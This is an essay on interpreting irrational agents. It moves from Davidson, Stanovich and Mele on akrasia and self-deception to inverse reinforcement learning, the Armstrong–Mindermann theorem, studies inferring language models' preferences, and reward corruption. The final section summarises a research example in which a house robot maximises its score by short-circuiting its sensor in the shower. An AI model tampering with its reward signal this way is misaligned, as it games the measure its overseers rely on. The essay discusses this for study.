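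In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich argues more generally that reflective equilibrium can't tell us which of several ways of thinking is better. People who start with different intuitions may end up with different rules, each in equilibrium.

In *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994), the philosopher Edward Stein finds Cohen's argument appealing at first, but objects that our standards of reasoning depend on mathematics, science and philosophical argument as well as everyday intuitions. These other sources can lead us to reject a way of reasoning that comes naturally to nearly everyone. A new proof in probability theory, for example, may change how people should reason about dice without changing how anybody's mind works.

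Cohen's comparison with grammar is also weaker than it looks, because "sleeped" would be correct English if all English speakers started saying it, but GRGRRR wouldn't turn up more often than RGRRR even if everyone bet on it. Cohen was right, however, that an experimenter can apply the wrong standard. In the medical problem, for example, an experimenter could easily mark a reasonable answer wrong.

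### Who gets the textbook answer

Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence about this by comparing people's abilities with their answers. If the experimenters are wrong and the usual answer to the Linda problem is reasonable, the best reasoners should give it at least as often as everyone else. Stanovich and West gave the problem to 150 students, and 121 made the usual error. The 29 who avoided it had scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT, an American university entrance test. More able students also did better on Wason's card problem.

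Statistical training has a similar effect when people can compare the two statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman gave the version with ratings to 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and only 36 per cent made the error, compared with 82 per cent of untrained students. But when the two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85 per cent of a group of doctoral students in decision science ranked them in the wrong order. Training seems to have helped people notice when the rule applied, without changing which answer felt right.

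This is evidence that the usual answer is often a mistake, but it isn't conclusive. Students who do well in tests may take "probable" in its mathematical sense because they are better at guessing what a tester wants. Stanovich and West found that more able students were no more likely to give the textbook answer on some problems like the medical test, where psychologists disagree more about the right answer. The argument is more credible because it doesn't support the textbook answer every time.

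### An end to the rationality wars?

Samuels and colleagues argue that the central claims of two groups of psychologists who study reasoning about chance are compatible. Tversky and Kahneman's followers claim that people regularly go wrong on many problems, often because they rely on rules of thumb such as resemblance. Evolutionary psychologists claim that people reason well on many other problems, because natural selection shaped some mental mechanisms to handle the kinds of information our ancestors had. Samuels and colleagues think that some psychologists have exaggerated these claims, writing as though people were hopeless at dealing with chance or as though there were nothing to worry about.

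Gigerenzer's own work supports this compromise. He taught doctors to convert percentages into counts so that they would make better diagnoses, which implies that their earlier reasoning was flawed. Tversky and Kahneman, on the other side, had themselves found that counts reduce errors, and they often said that rules of thumb give the right answer.

Samuels and colleagues admit that some disagreements remain, including one about whether a single event has a probability. Gigerenzer pointed out that on a strict frequentist view, probabilities are proportions of groups, such as the proportion of 50-year-old men who die within a year. Since Linda is one person, no answer about her could break the laws of probability. Samuels and colleagues reply that the question would then be as meaningless as "Is Linda taller than?", and the right response would be "Huh?" People who confidently chose an answer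 would still have made a mistake. The objection also doesn't apply to the die or to the question about what percentage of men have had heart attacks.

The settlement works as an account of how well people reason overall, since neither side's evidence shows that people are always or never irrational. It is less useful for interpreting a particular answer, because Samuels and colleagues leave open how to apply probability theory to problems like the medical test. An interpreter has to know how to apply it before she can say whether the person made a mistake.

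### How much error charity can allow

These experiments are strong evidence against the rule that an interpreter should never judge people irrational. To avoid judging the students who bet on the longer sequence irrational, she would have to credit them with a strange desire, such as a wish to own the prettier sequence even if it cost them money. Students with that desire should stick to their choice after hearing the correct argument, but most people shown the argument accepted it.

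The principle of humanity fits the results much better than charity does. Resemblance is often a good guide to what is likely, so people understandably rely on it even when it isn't. An interpreter can therefore ascribe a systematic error that most people make and that persists despite several attempts to correct it.

An interpreter couldn't find errors like this in everything a person thinks. We can tell that the students misjudged Linda only by assuming that they understood the description, knew what bank tellers and feminists are, and wanted to win the $10. They also obeyed the rule about "and" when there was no description to distract them. If they had broken it everywhere, we would have had good reason to doubt that their word "and" meant *and*. Davidson can accept all these results, because he held only that we recognise irrationality in people who mostly make sense.

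The results are a bigger problem for an interpreter who wants exact credences. Tversky and Kahneman quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that inside every incoherent person "there is a coherent one trying to get out", and say they doubt it. They asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the typical estimate was about 13. When they asked other students about seven-letter words with "n" as the second-last letter, which include all the "-ing" words, the typical estimate was about 5.

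Ruth's opinion about rain may depend on the question in the same way. She might say the chance is 20 per cent if her neighbour asks whether it will rain, but picture a storm vividly and say 60 per cent if he asks whether one will come in from the sea and bring rain. If he put the two answers side by side, she would probably correct herself, but she could either raise the first or lower the second. Until she does, he has no good reason to treat either number as her real credence, so he can't use either to work out how much she minds getting wet.

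## How irrational action can still make sense

Ruth says she would be better off in bed, then stays up watching television. If her neighbour assumes she is rational and infers her desires from her actions, he has to conclude that she wanted television more than sleep and thought it the better choice. He would reason the same way whatever she did, so he could never find her acting against her better judgement.

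Philosophers call such action akrasia, or weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* reports that Plato's Socrates denied that it ever happens. He held that no one who knows or believes they could do something better carries on with what they are doing. On that view, Ruth either didn't really think going to bed was better or couldn't have gone.

### Three claims that seem inconsistent

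Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints his 1970 paper "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?", which states the puzzle as three claims. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and thinks she is free to do either, she will do the first if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges that one action would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
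3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better.

The first two claims imply that Ruth will go to bed if she judges that better, which seems to rule out the third. Davidson found all three self-evident.

One way out is to reject the second claim, since people often think they ought to do something they don't want to do. Davidson replied that "ought" may mean only what other people expect, and that a sincere judgement about what is better should show in what someone is inclined to do. Another way out is to say that passion overpowers people, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children. But people who are overpowered don't act intentionally, and many people give in to temptation calmly.

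Davidson also wanted to separate the puzzle from morality. Suppose you are in bed after a hard day and remember that you haven't brushed your teeth. Your teeth are strong, and getting up may spoil your night's sleep. You judge that you would do better to stay in bed, but the feeling that you ought to brush is too strong, and you get up. You act from duty against your better judgement, so an interpreter can't identify someone's better judgement just by looking for the most respectable motive.

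### What the reasons support and what we conclude

Davidson's solution starts from two rules for forecasting the weather, that it will almost certainly rain if the barometer is falling, and that it almost certainly won't if the sky is red at night. On an evening with both signs, we would contradict ourselves if we drew both conclusions. The rules must therefore mean that a falling barometer makes rain likely and a red sky makes it unlikely, so we still have to decide what to expect when we see both.

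Reasons for action work the same way. Protecting your teeth counts in favour of getting up, and losing sleep counts against it. Even "given everything I know, staying in bed is better" is a conditional judgement, because it is about what certain reasons support. To act, you also need an all-out judgement that one action is better, with no "given" attached.

Davidson applied the first two claims to all-out judgements and the third to conditional ones, which removes the contradiction. The person who gets up judges that staying in bed is better given all his reasons, but he judges all-out that getting up is better. His fault is like believing a forecast that the total evidence doesn't support. He breaks Davidson's principle of continence, which is to do what you judge best given all the available reasons. Davidson later argued that anyone who acts on reasons at all must mostly follow this principle,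 so someone who breaks it is irrational by his own standards as well as the interpreter's.

The solution also lets Davidson keep his view that reasons are causes, because the reason that moves someone most need not be the one he thinks best. But it implies that nobody can make an all-out judgement that one action is better and then freely do the other. Many people would say they have done exactly that, and Davidson has to redescribe what happened. His solution makes akrasia hard to observe, too. An interpreter can infer only the all-out judgement from an action, so he needs other evidence of what the person thought all the reasons supported.

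### The man who went back for the branch

In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Davidson asked how anyone comes to ignore his own better judgement, and adapted a case from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and endangering people there. He gets off, returns to the park and puts the branch back on the path.

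He has a reason for each step, however odd this looks. But suppose that, on the tram, he judges that the danger doesn't justify the time and trouble of going back, and he goes back anyway. His desire to remove the danger then plays two roles. It is a reason to go back, but one he has already weighed and found too weak. It also causes him to ignore his principle of acting on his best judgement, without being a reason to reject that principle, because a branch in a hedge has no bearing on whether the principle is sound.

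So one of his mental states causes another without being a reason for it. This is ordinary between two people. If I want you to come into my garden, I may grow a beautiful flower there, and you may come in because you crave a closer look at it. My desire caused your craving, but it wasn't your reason for anything, and you may not know about it.

Davidson proposed that something similar can happen within one person if we think of the mind as having parts, each more consistent than the whole. One part of the man's mind would contain his judgement that going back isn't worth it, along with the beliefs and desires that support it. The other would contain his worry about the branch and his plan to move it. The parts can share most of their beliefs, and Davidson denied that they had to be little agents. Neither part has to be unconscious, since the man may know exactly how silly he is being.

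### Believing what you want to believe

Davidson used the same idea to explain self-deception in "Deception and Division" (1986). In his example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and his instructor is discouraging, but he knows the examiner and trusts his own charm. He sees that the evidence as a whole points to failure, but the thought is so painful that he sets out to believe he will pass by dwelling on whatever is encouraging.

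On Davidson's account, Carlos still believes that he will probably fail, because that belief keeps him looking for comfort. He therefore has two conflicting beliefs, but he never combines them into "I will pass and I won't" because a boundary in his mind keeps them apart. David Pears and Kent Bach thought that self-deceivers can't stay so aware of the truth. Davidson answered that if Carlos were completely unaware of it, his beliefs would be consistent and there would be no irrationality left to explain.

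People can also have conflicting beliefs without any wish to deceive themselves. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis recalls that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. He used different fragments of this picture in different situations, never all of it at once. When he put the pieces together, he immediately concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west. This prompt correction lets an interpreter distinguish Lewis's case from that of Carlos, who has a motive to change the subject.

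The American philosopher Alfred Mele thinks Carlos can deceive himself without having a divided mind or intending to do so. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), Mele argued that wanting something to be true can bias how people gather and interpret evidence. Carlos remembers his good lessons because they are pleasant to remember, and takes his instructor's warnings as a trick to make him practise. He ends up with a belief his evidence doesn't support, without ever having to believe the opposite. Mele also drew on research suggesting that people demand less evidence for a belief when wrongly rejecting it would do them more harm. This helps explain why a jealous husband sees signs of an affair everywhere, though he would hate his wife to be having one.

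Mele's account is simpler and probably fits most cases. Davidson's does better if Carlos acts on both beliefs, for example by promising to drive his friends to the coast next month while buying himself a year's bus pass. Even then, he may just be about 60 per cent confident and hedging. We could test this by offering him bets at home and in front of his friends. If he is hedging, he should accept roughly the same odds in both settings. In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen defends Davidson against John Heil, who objected that the divided mind is implausible and that other models can explain irrationality without it.

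### Breaking a resolution

The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 1999 that akrasia differs from weakness of will. In his view, people are weak-willed when they give up their resolutions too easily. A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. If Ruth resolves to be in bed by eleven, and at eleven persuades herself that one more episode would be best, she acts on her judgement at the time but is still weak-willed. Someone who thinks he should give up meat but has never resolved to is akratic, but not weak-willed, when he eats a burger.

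Giving up a resolution isn't always weak-willed. A man who has resolved to run every morning should stop if he breaks his ankle, so Holton needs a standard for when it is reasonable to reconsider a resolution. In 2012 he and Joshua May reported experiments on how people use the phrase "weakness of will". They concluded that several factors affect when people apply it and that no single condition defines it.

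### The smoker at the till

Suppose Dan pays £200 on Monday for a course to help him stop smoking. He thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of stopping with the course and no chance without it. If he is rational, stopping is worth at least £400 to him, because half of £400 is £200. The clinic tells him that smoking during the course would cut his chance to 20 per cent, and he believes it. On Friday he buys a packet of cigarettes for £15.

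Suppose smoking a packet is worth £30 to Dan and stopping is worth exactly £400. Buying the packet then costs him £15 plus 0.3 × £400, or £135. An interpreter who insists that Dan is rational and that his beliefs and desires haven't changed must conclude that the packet is really worth at least £135 to him. Here are three other explanations, with invented numbers.

| | Value of stopping | Drop in his chance, as he sees it | Full cost of the packet |
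|---|---|---|---|
| His preferences have changed | £30 | 0.3 | £15 + £9 = £24 |
| He has deceived himself | £400 | 0.02 | £15 + £8 = £23 |
| His mind is divided | £400 | 0.3 | £15 + £120 = £135 |

If his preferences have changed, then on Friday he cares much less about stopping than he did on Monday. He is inconsistent over time, but at the till he does what he thinks best. If he has deceived himself, he still cares about stopping but has come to think that one packet hardly matters. In either case, he thinks a £30 pleasure is worth buying. The last explanation is the only one on which he buys the packet while thinking it isn't worth the cost.

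To find out which explanation is right, we could offer him £50 for his place on the course. If his preferences have changed, he should accept, because a 50 per cent chance of something worth £30 is worth only £15 to him. On the other two explanations, the place is still worth about £200 to him, so he should refuse. To tell those two apart, we could ask how much one packet would harm his own chances and someone else's. If he gives the clinic's figure for other people and a much smaller one for himself, without any good reason for the difference, he has probably deceived himself. If he gives the clinic's figure for both, says that he is being an idiot and buys the cigarettes anyway, a divided mind is the more likely explanation.

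Under any of the three explanations, he is weak-willed in Holton's sense if he resolved on Monday to resist the cravings he expected and dropped the resolution on Friday without learning anything new. Throwing away his lighter on Monday would be evidence of such a resolution.

These tests can fail. The offer of £50 might itself remind Dan why he joined the course, and he may call himself an idiot only because the shopkeeper looks disapproving. As with Lewis's compulsive thief, several compromises may fit him equally well.

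### Which desires are his own?

If Dan's mind is divided, he wants both to smoke and to stop, and an interpreter may want to know which desire is really his. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that we look at which desires people want to act on. An addict who hates his craving doesn't identify with it. By this test, Dan's payment is good evidence that the desire to stop is really his, because he spent £200 on weakening his desire to smoke and, as far as we know, nothing on weakening his desire to stop.

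Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and asked what gives it special authority. Someone who grew up believing that dancing is sinful might pay to be rid of her desire to dance, even though dancing is one of the things she cares about most. Dan's case is more convincing because he also has good reasons to stop, which he accepts when he is calm. But this assumes that his calm moods are the ones to trust.

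Finding a boundary in the mind wouldn't settle the question either. Davidson noticed that when people reform their own characters, a mental state also changes a desire without being a reason for the change from the standpoint of that desire. If Dan's concern for his health finally removes his craving, it won't do so by giving him a reason based on the craving. The case of the man with the branch has the same pattern, but we admire Dan's change as self-improvement.

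### Does a divided mind make interpretation too easy?

An interpreter who can add parts to a mind whenever she likes can make sense of anything. She could give Dan a new part for each purchase, with exactly the beliefs and desires that make the purchase rational, and nothing he did would count against her interpretation. Davidson admitted that dividing the mind conflicts with charity. His holism provides some limit, since Carlos's two beliefs are both about a driving test only if each belongs to a large network of beliefs about tests, and the two networks mostly overlap. But this doesn't show where to draw the boundary between parts. Davidson said that such boundaries help us describe irrationality coherently, and that we don't discover them by introspection.

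In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that such divisions explain nothing. He imagines a man called Magellan whose beliefs about two streets conflict as Lewis's did. Magellan supposedly gives directions based on whichever fragment of his beliefs is active. But a fragment is active just when it guides what he does, so this means only that he acts on certain beliefs when he acts on them. Psychologists can do better by finding out what brings a belief to mind. For example, seeing the letters "Sal" may help you remember the capital of Oregon. Norby thinks we no longer need the fragments once we have such findings.

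He adds that it isn't enough to say that people act on their beliefs in *some* circumstances, because they also sometimes act on things they merely accept, such as a small mistake they let pass to keep a conversation moving.

Norby's objection works well when an interpreter divides Dan's mind only to explain why he bought one packet of cigarettes. It is weaker if many attitudes change together. Suppose that whenever Dan has had a drink, he buys cigarettes, doubts the clinic's figures and makes plans with his smoking friends, and that by morning all of this has reversed. A short description, made up of two sets of attitudes and a rule about drink, would then predict a lot of his behaviour, which is what Dennett required of a real pattern. Psychologists would have to find out how often people are like this, and Norby's evidence suggests that it may be rare, since a cue can bring back one memory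 without bringing back others stored in the same system. If nothing about Dan changes on Friday except that he wants a cigarette, a craving explains the purchase just as well as a second part of his mind does.

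## How the problem returns in machines that infer human values

Dan buys cigarettes while paying for a course to help him stop smoking. A shopping program designed to serve him well has to work out whether he wants cigarettes or is failing to act on what he wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to infer what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to choose actions that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts from someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. This is useful for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to score.

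A program that infers a person's values from their behaviour needs an assumption about how the person plans. The simplest is that they always do whatever earns the most reward, but even this doesn't determine what the rewards are. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward of zero for every action fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

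In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a program can infer about a person's preferences without information about how well that person plans. They described a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, good or faulty, that turns rewards into behaviour. They assumed that the program was already given what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person for longer couldn't help.

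Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, which is the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. This is because we can always define a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are.

Suppose Ruth takes her umbrella on wet Tuesdays but leaves it at home on wet Mondays, when she is in a rush. The first three pairs below are Armstrong and Mindermann's, applied to her. The last is what most people would say about her.

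| Planner | Wet Tuesday: take / leave | Wet Monday: take / leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: picks the highest reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Indifferent: takes it on Tuesdays and leaves it on Mondays, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Mostly rational, but forgets things on Mondays | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

All four pairs predict exactly what she does. Under the first, she prefers to go without her umbrella on Mondays. Under the second, she wants nothing at all. Under the third, she always does what she least wants to do.

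### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a pair can also produce the person's behaviour, by running the planner on the rewards. A few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the first three pairs. For example, the fully rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. So all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

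The sensible pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how large this effect is and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that the planner and rewards together contain more information than the behaviour does.

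Armstrong and Mindermann only conjectured that the sensible pair of planner and reward is longer than its rivals. One could reply that the shortest program for producing human behaviour might itself combine ordinary human desires with ordinary human failings, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as the others. But that would only produce a tie, and it would leave another rival, which reverses the sign of every reward in the sensible pair and has the planner treat low rewards as high ones. This takes very little extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants to stay dry from someone who wants to get wet but acts in ways that keep them dry.

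The choice of programming language matters, as it does in Millhouse's test for real patterns. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, but they would first have to know which pair that was.

### How far this resembles Quine

Some changes to a reward function don't affect which behaviour is best. Suppose we give Ruth 5 points whenever she enters the kitchen and take 5 away whenever she leaves it. If she starts and ends each day in bed, these points add up to zero, whatever she does in between. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even a program with a correct model of how someone plans can't detect changes of this general kind from their behaviour.

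This resembles the inscrutability of reference, where a new meaning for "gavagai" and changes to the meanings of other words cancel out in the whole sentence. Here we change the scores for single steps without changing which day is best for Ruth.

The trade-off between the planner and the rewards is more like the one between meaning and belief, which we saw when Kurt said that emeralds are blue. On wet Mondays, Ruth may have an ordinary desire and plan badly for it, or she may have an odd desire and plan well.

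The comparison fails on evidence, because Quine claimed that rival translations would be compatible with every physical fact, including facts about the brain, while Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only about behaviour. They give an example in which looking inside the agent would help. Alice has a strong poker hand and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. If she wants his money, she may call because her cards will probably win. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she may call because his confidence suggests that his cards are better.

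They wrote a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who read the code could tell the programs apart, provided that the variable called "board" represents the cards on the table. Nobody has labelled the variables in Alice's brain, and Dennett would say that finding the right labels is another problem of interpretation. A realist like Fodor could accept the theorem and still hold that her brain determines what she wants.

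The theorem also allows planners that no psychologist would take seriously. Quine's claim was much stronger in that respect, since he held that his rival translation manuals would all be good enough to use. But Armstrong and Mindermann come closer to him when they define a "reasonable" pair as one that fits human judgements about rationality. They point out that these judgements vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. If there is no other standard, there may be no fact about exactly which pair is correct.

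### Why a longer message doesn't settle it

McCarthy argued that a long enough coded message almost certainly has only one sensible solution. His argument doesn't show that enough behaviour has only one sensible interpretation, because the theorem makes different assumptions. In McCarthy's cipher, the key is a single rearrangement of the alphabet, however long the message is. A planner can have a separate instruction for every situation, which is like having a new key for every letter. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, and without the pad a codebreaker can't rule out any message of the right length.

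The codebreaker also knows that the message is in English and can reject any decoding that produces gibberish. A program that allows every reward function has no such basis for ruling any out. If we allow only planners with a few familiar faults, and only rewards that a human might plausibly have, more behaviour should narrow the choice, as more ciphertext does for the codebreaker.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such limits "normative assumptions", and say we can't infer them from behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't good. People rarely state such assumptions because they seem obvious. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complicated to write by hand.

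### Random slips or particular mistakes

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in value. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 1 and taking the umbrella is worth 2 more to Ruth than leaving it, she takes it about 88 per cent of the time.

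Assuming that people are noisily rational is a form of charity, because it treats every mistake as a random slip. If Ruth leaves her umbrella at home on nine wet Mondays out of ten, the program will infer that leaving it is worth 2.2 more to her on those days than taking it, rather than that she is forgetful. The figure is 2.2 because she leaves it nine times as often as she takes it, and e^2.2 is about 9. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that this kind of model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening. A good fit is therefore no evidence that someone is noisily rational, and the inferred rewards may not be the person's own.

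The alternative is to build particular human failings into the model, much as the principle of humanity lets an interpreter ascribe mistakes that she can understand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and impatience. It gives the example of a smoker like Dan, who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that left out such failings could predict his behaviour well and still get his values wrong.

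They used simple maps on which someone walks to a place to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a doughnut shop and she eats there instead. In their model, people divide the value of a future meal by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in steps and k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1, the cafe is worth 10 and the doughnuts are worth 6. At the start, the doughnuts are four steps away and worth 6/5 = 1.2 to her, while the cafe is six steps away and worth 10/7 = 1.43, so she sets off for the cafe. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth only 10/3 = 3.33.

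Alice is "naive", because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given the route, the program calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness. It can also explain the same walk quite differently. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, for instance, she may have gone that way because she thought it was open.

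Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew which places were open, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.
- They showed other people just one route, without the earlier trips or any information about what the walker knew, and asked for explanations in their own words. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. The three kinds of explanation that fitted best according to the model were also people's three most common. False beliefs and ordinary preferences did better than temptation.
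- They showed 50 people three trips, two ending at the doughnut chain and one at the cafe. The program gave a probability of 59 per cent that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of people agreed. A model without impatience concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts.

The last result had a margin of error of seven percentage points, so people may have been evenly divided. But an even split would still suggest that many people don't simply assume that what someone chooses most often is what they like best.

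The experiments show that the program reasons somewhat like people do, but they don't show that either is right about what the walker wants. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement. Their program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by considering only a few planners, none of them anti-rational. It also takes the walker's real preference to be the value of a meal before any discount for delay. That matches the "tempted" interpretation of Ruth's impatience, but someone who preferred the "eager" interpretation could use the same formula.

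### Learning how people plan

If either the planner or the rewards are known, a program has a much better chance of finding the other. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a program on behaviour for which they already knew the rewards. It learned to infer the rewards behind new behaviour of the same kind, without any assumption about how the behaviour arose. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A second program, trained on the inferred rewards, scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 1 (the object reached its goal). One trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and programs that imitated the arm made no progress.

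The method even worked on an arm that reached for the mirror image of its target, because the program could use the known rewards to learn how to interpret the behaviour. But somebody must already know what the people in the training data wanted, and the people the method is then used on must make the same kinds of mistakes. Researchers can set the rewards in a laboratory game, but people may not plan their lives the way they play games. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes the opposite approach, recovering the biases of simulated agents whose rewards the researchers already know. It leaves inferring biases and rewards together to later work.

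A program can also ask for help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot allows that a person may have ignored some feature of a task because they weren't paying attention rather than because they didn't care about it. It asks for new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features and treats these as better evidence. This method assumes the request changes what people attend to but not what they want, much as Ruth's observer had to assume that a forecast changed only her beliefs.

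Even if a program is given someone's goal and assumes they plan perfectly, it may not be able to infer their beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that correctly predicts the effects of two treatments on its usual patients. They describe two sets of causal beliefs that both fit everything the AI has done so far but differ about patients who also take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. Under one set, the first treatment has a 20 per cent chance of success and the second 80 per cent, so the AI would choose the second. Under the other, the chances are 80 and 40 per cent, so it would choose the first. Observers could learn which set the AI holds by watching it treat patients on the drug, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even after every situation has been observed.

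### Language models as interpreters and as subjects

Language models are trained on human writing, so they may have absorbed many of the assumptions that nobody can list. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to generate a person's possible preferences and estimate how likely each preference makes each action. It then uses the rules of probability to weigh these preferences against what the person does. This excludes the anti-rational planner as long as the language model never generates it.

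But the model may also absorb people's errors. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' predictions with a large collection of human decisions and found that the models were too charitable. Yet the models' inferences from other people's choices were close to those people make, which suggests that people are too charitable as well.

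*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports a cruder mistake in two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. The researchers told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so that preference shows nothing about which currency people like. The models still tended to favour Tenits in their own later choices.

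Other researchers have tried to infer the preferences of language models themselves. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play games about sharing money and protecting an environment. A model that contributes little may place no weight on the other player's interests, or it may not look far enough ahead. Estimating preferences and decision flaws together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted perfectly on the priorities in their instructions. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, its estimated weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The models' preferences may have differed between the two games, or the account of their flaws may have suited one game better. Abels and colleagues accept that their method "does not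 establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making.

Evidence from inside a model could help, as it did with Alice's poker program. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had to find a key and reach a goal in a small maze. They estimated its beliefs about the maze from its internal activity, and its values from its moves. Then they measured how much value its moves lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it could reason first. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

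A person who did that would seem to have the right belief and fail to act on it. But Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values by assuming noisy rationality, so they may have counted some of its regular failures as values. The inferred values also predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions. Looking inside the model gave them separate evidence about what it believed, but they still had to assume something about how it planned in order to infer what it wanted.

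## Why interpretations that predict alike can differ when acted on

Davidson and Dennett judged an interpretation mainly by how well it explains and predicts what someone does. If two interpretations do this equally well, it doesn't matter which one an observer uses. The choice can matter a lot when a helper acts on one of them, because the helper changes the person's circumstances, and the change may be good for her under one interpretation but not under the other.

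### One cake or ten

Suppose Ruth eats one cake every evening. On the "fond" interpretation, each cake is worth +1 to her and she eats it because she enjoys it. On the "impulsive" interpretation, each cake is worth −1 to her and she eats it because she can't resist what is in front of her. So far, both interpretations have correctly predicted what she does.

Now a helper takes over her shopping. It can supply 0 to 10 cakes an evening, and she will eat them all. The helper's regret under a given interpretation is the value lost by not supplying the best number.

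| Cakes supplied | Value if fond | Regret if fond | Value if impulsive | Regret if impulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The loss is 10 if the helper acts on the wrong interpretation and 5 if it supplies five cakes, whichever interpretation is right. The helper won't discover a mistake by watching her, because on both interpretations she eats whatever it brings.

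When an observer predicts what Ruth will do, a mistake about what she wants can cancel out a mistake about how she plans. The helper keeps only the account of what she wants and does its own planning, so nothing cancels out a mistake in that account.

### Why the helper can't avoid half the loss

If the helper supplies n cakes, its regret is 10 − n when Ruth is fond and n when she is impulsive. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

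Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this for programs whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum score. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower score is wrong and it should bake cakes instead, or the baking score is wrong and it should stay in the shower.

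The proof pairs each possible reward function with its mirror image, in which anything worth r is worth 1 − r. With a suitable fault in the reward signal, the robot receives the same signals in both cases, so it behaves the same way. Any gain under one reward function is then an equal loss under the other. So however the robot behaves, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest regret that any behaviour could have.

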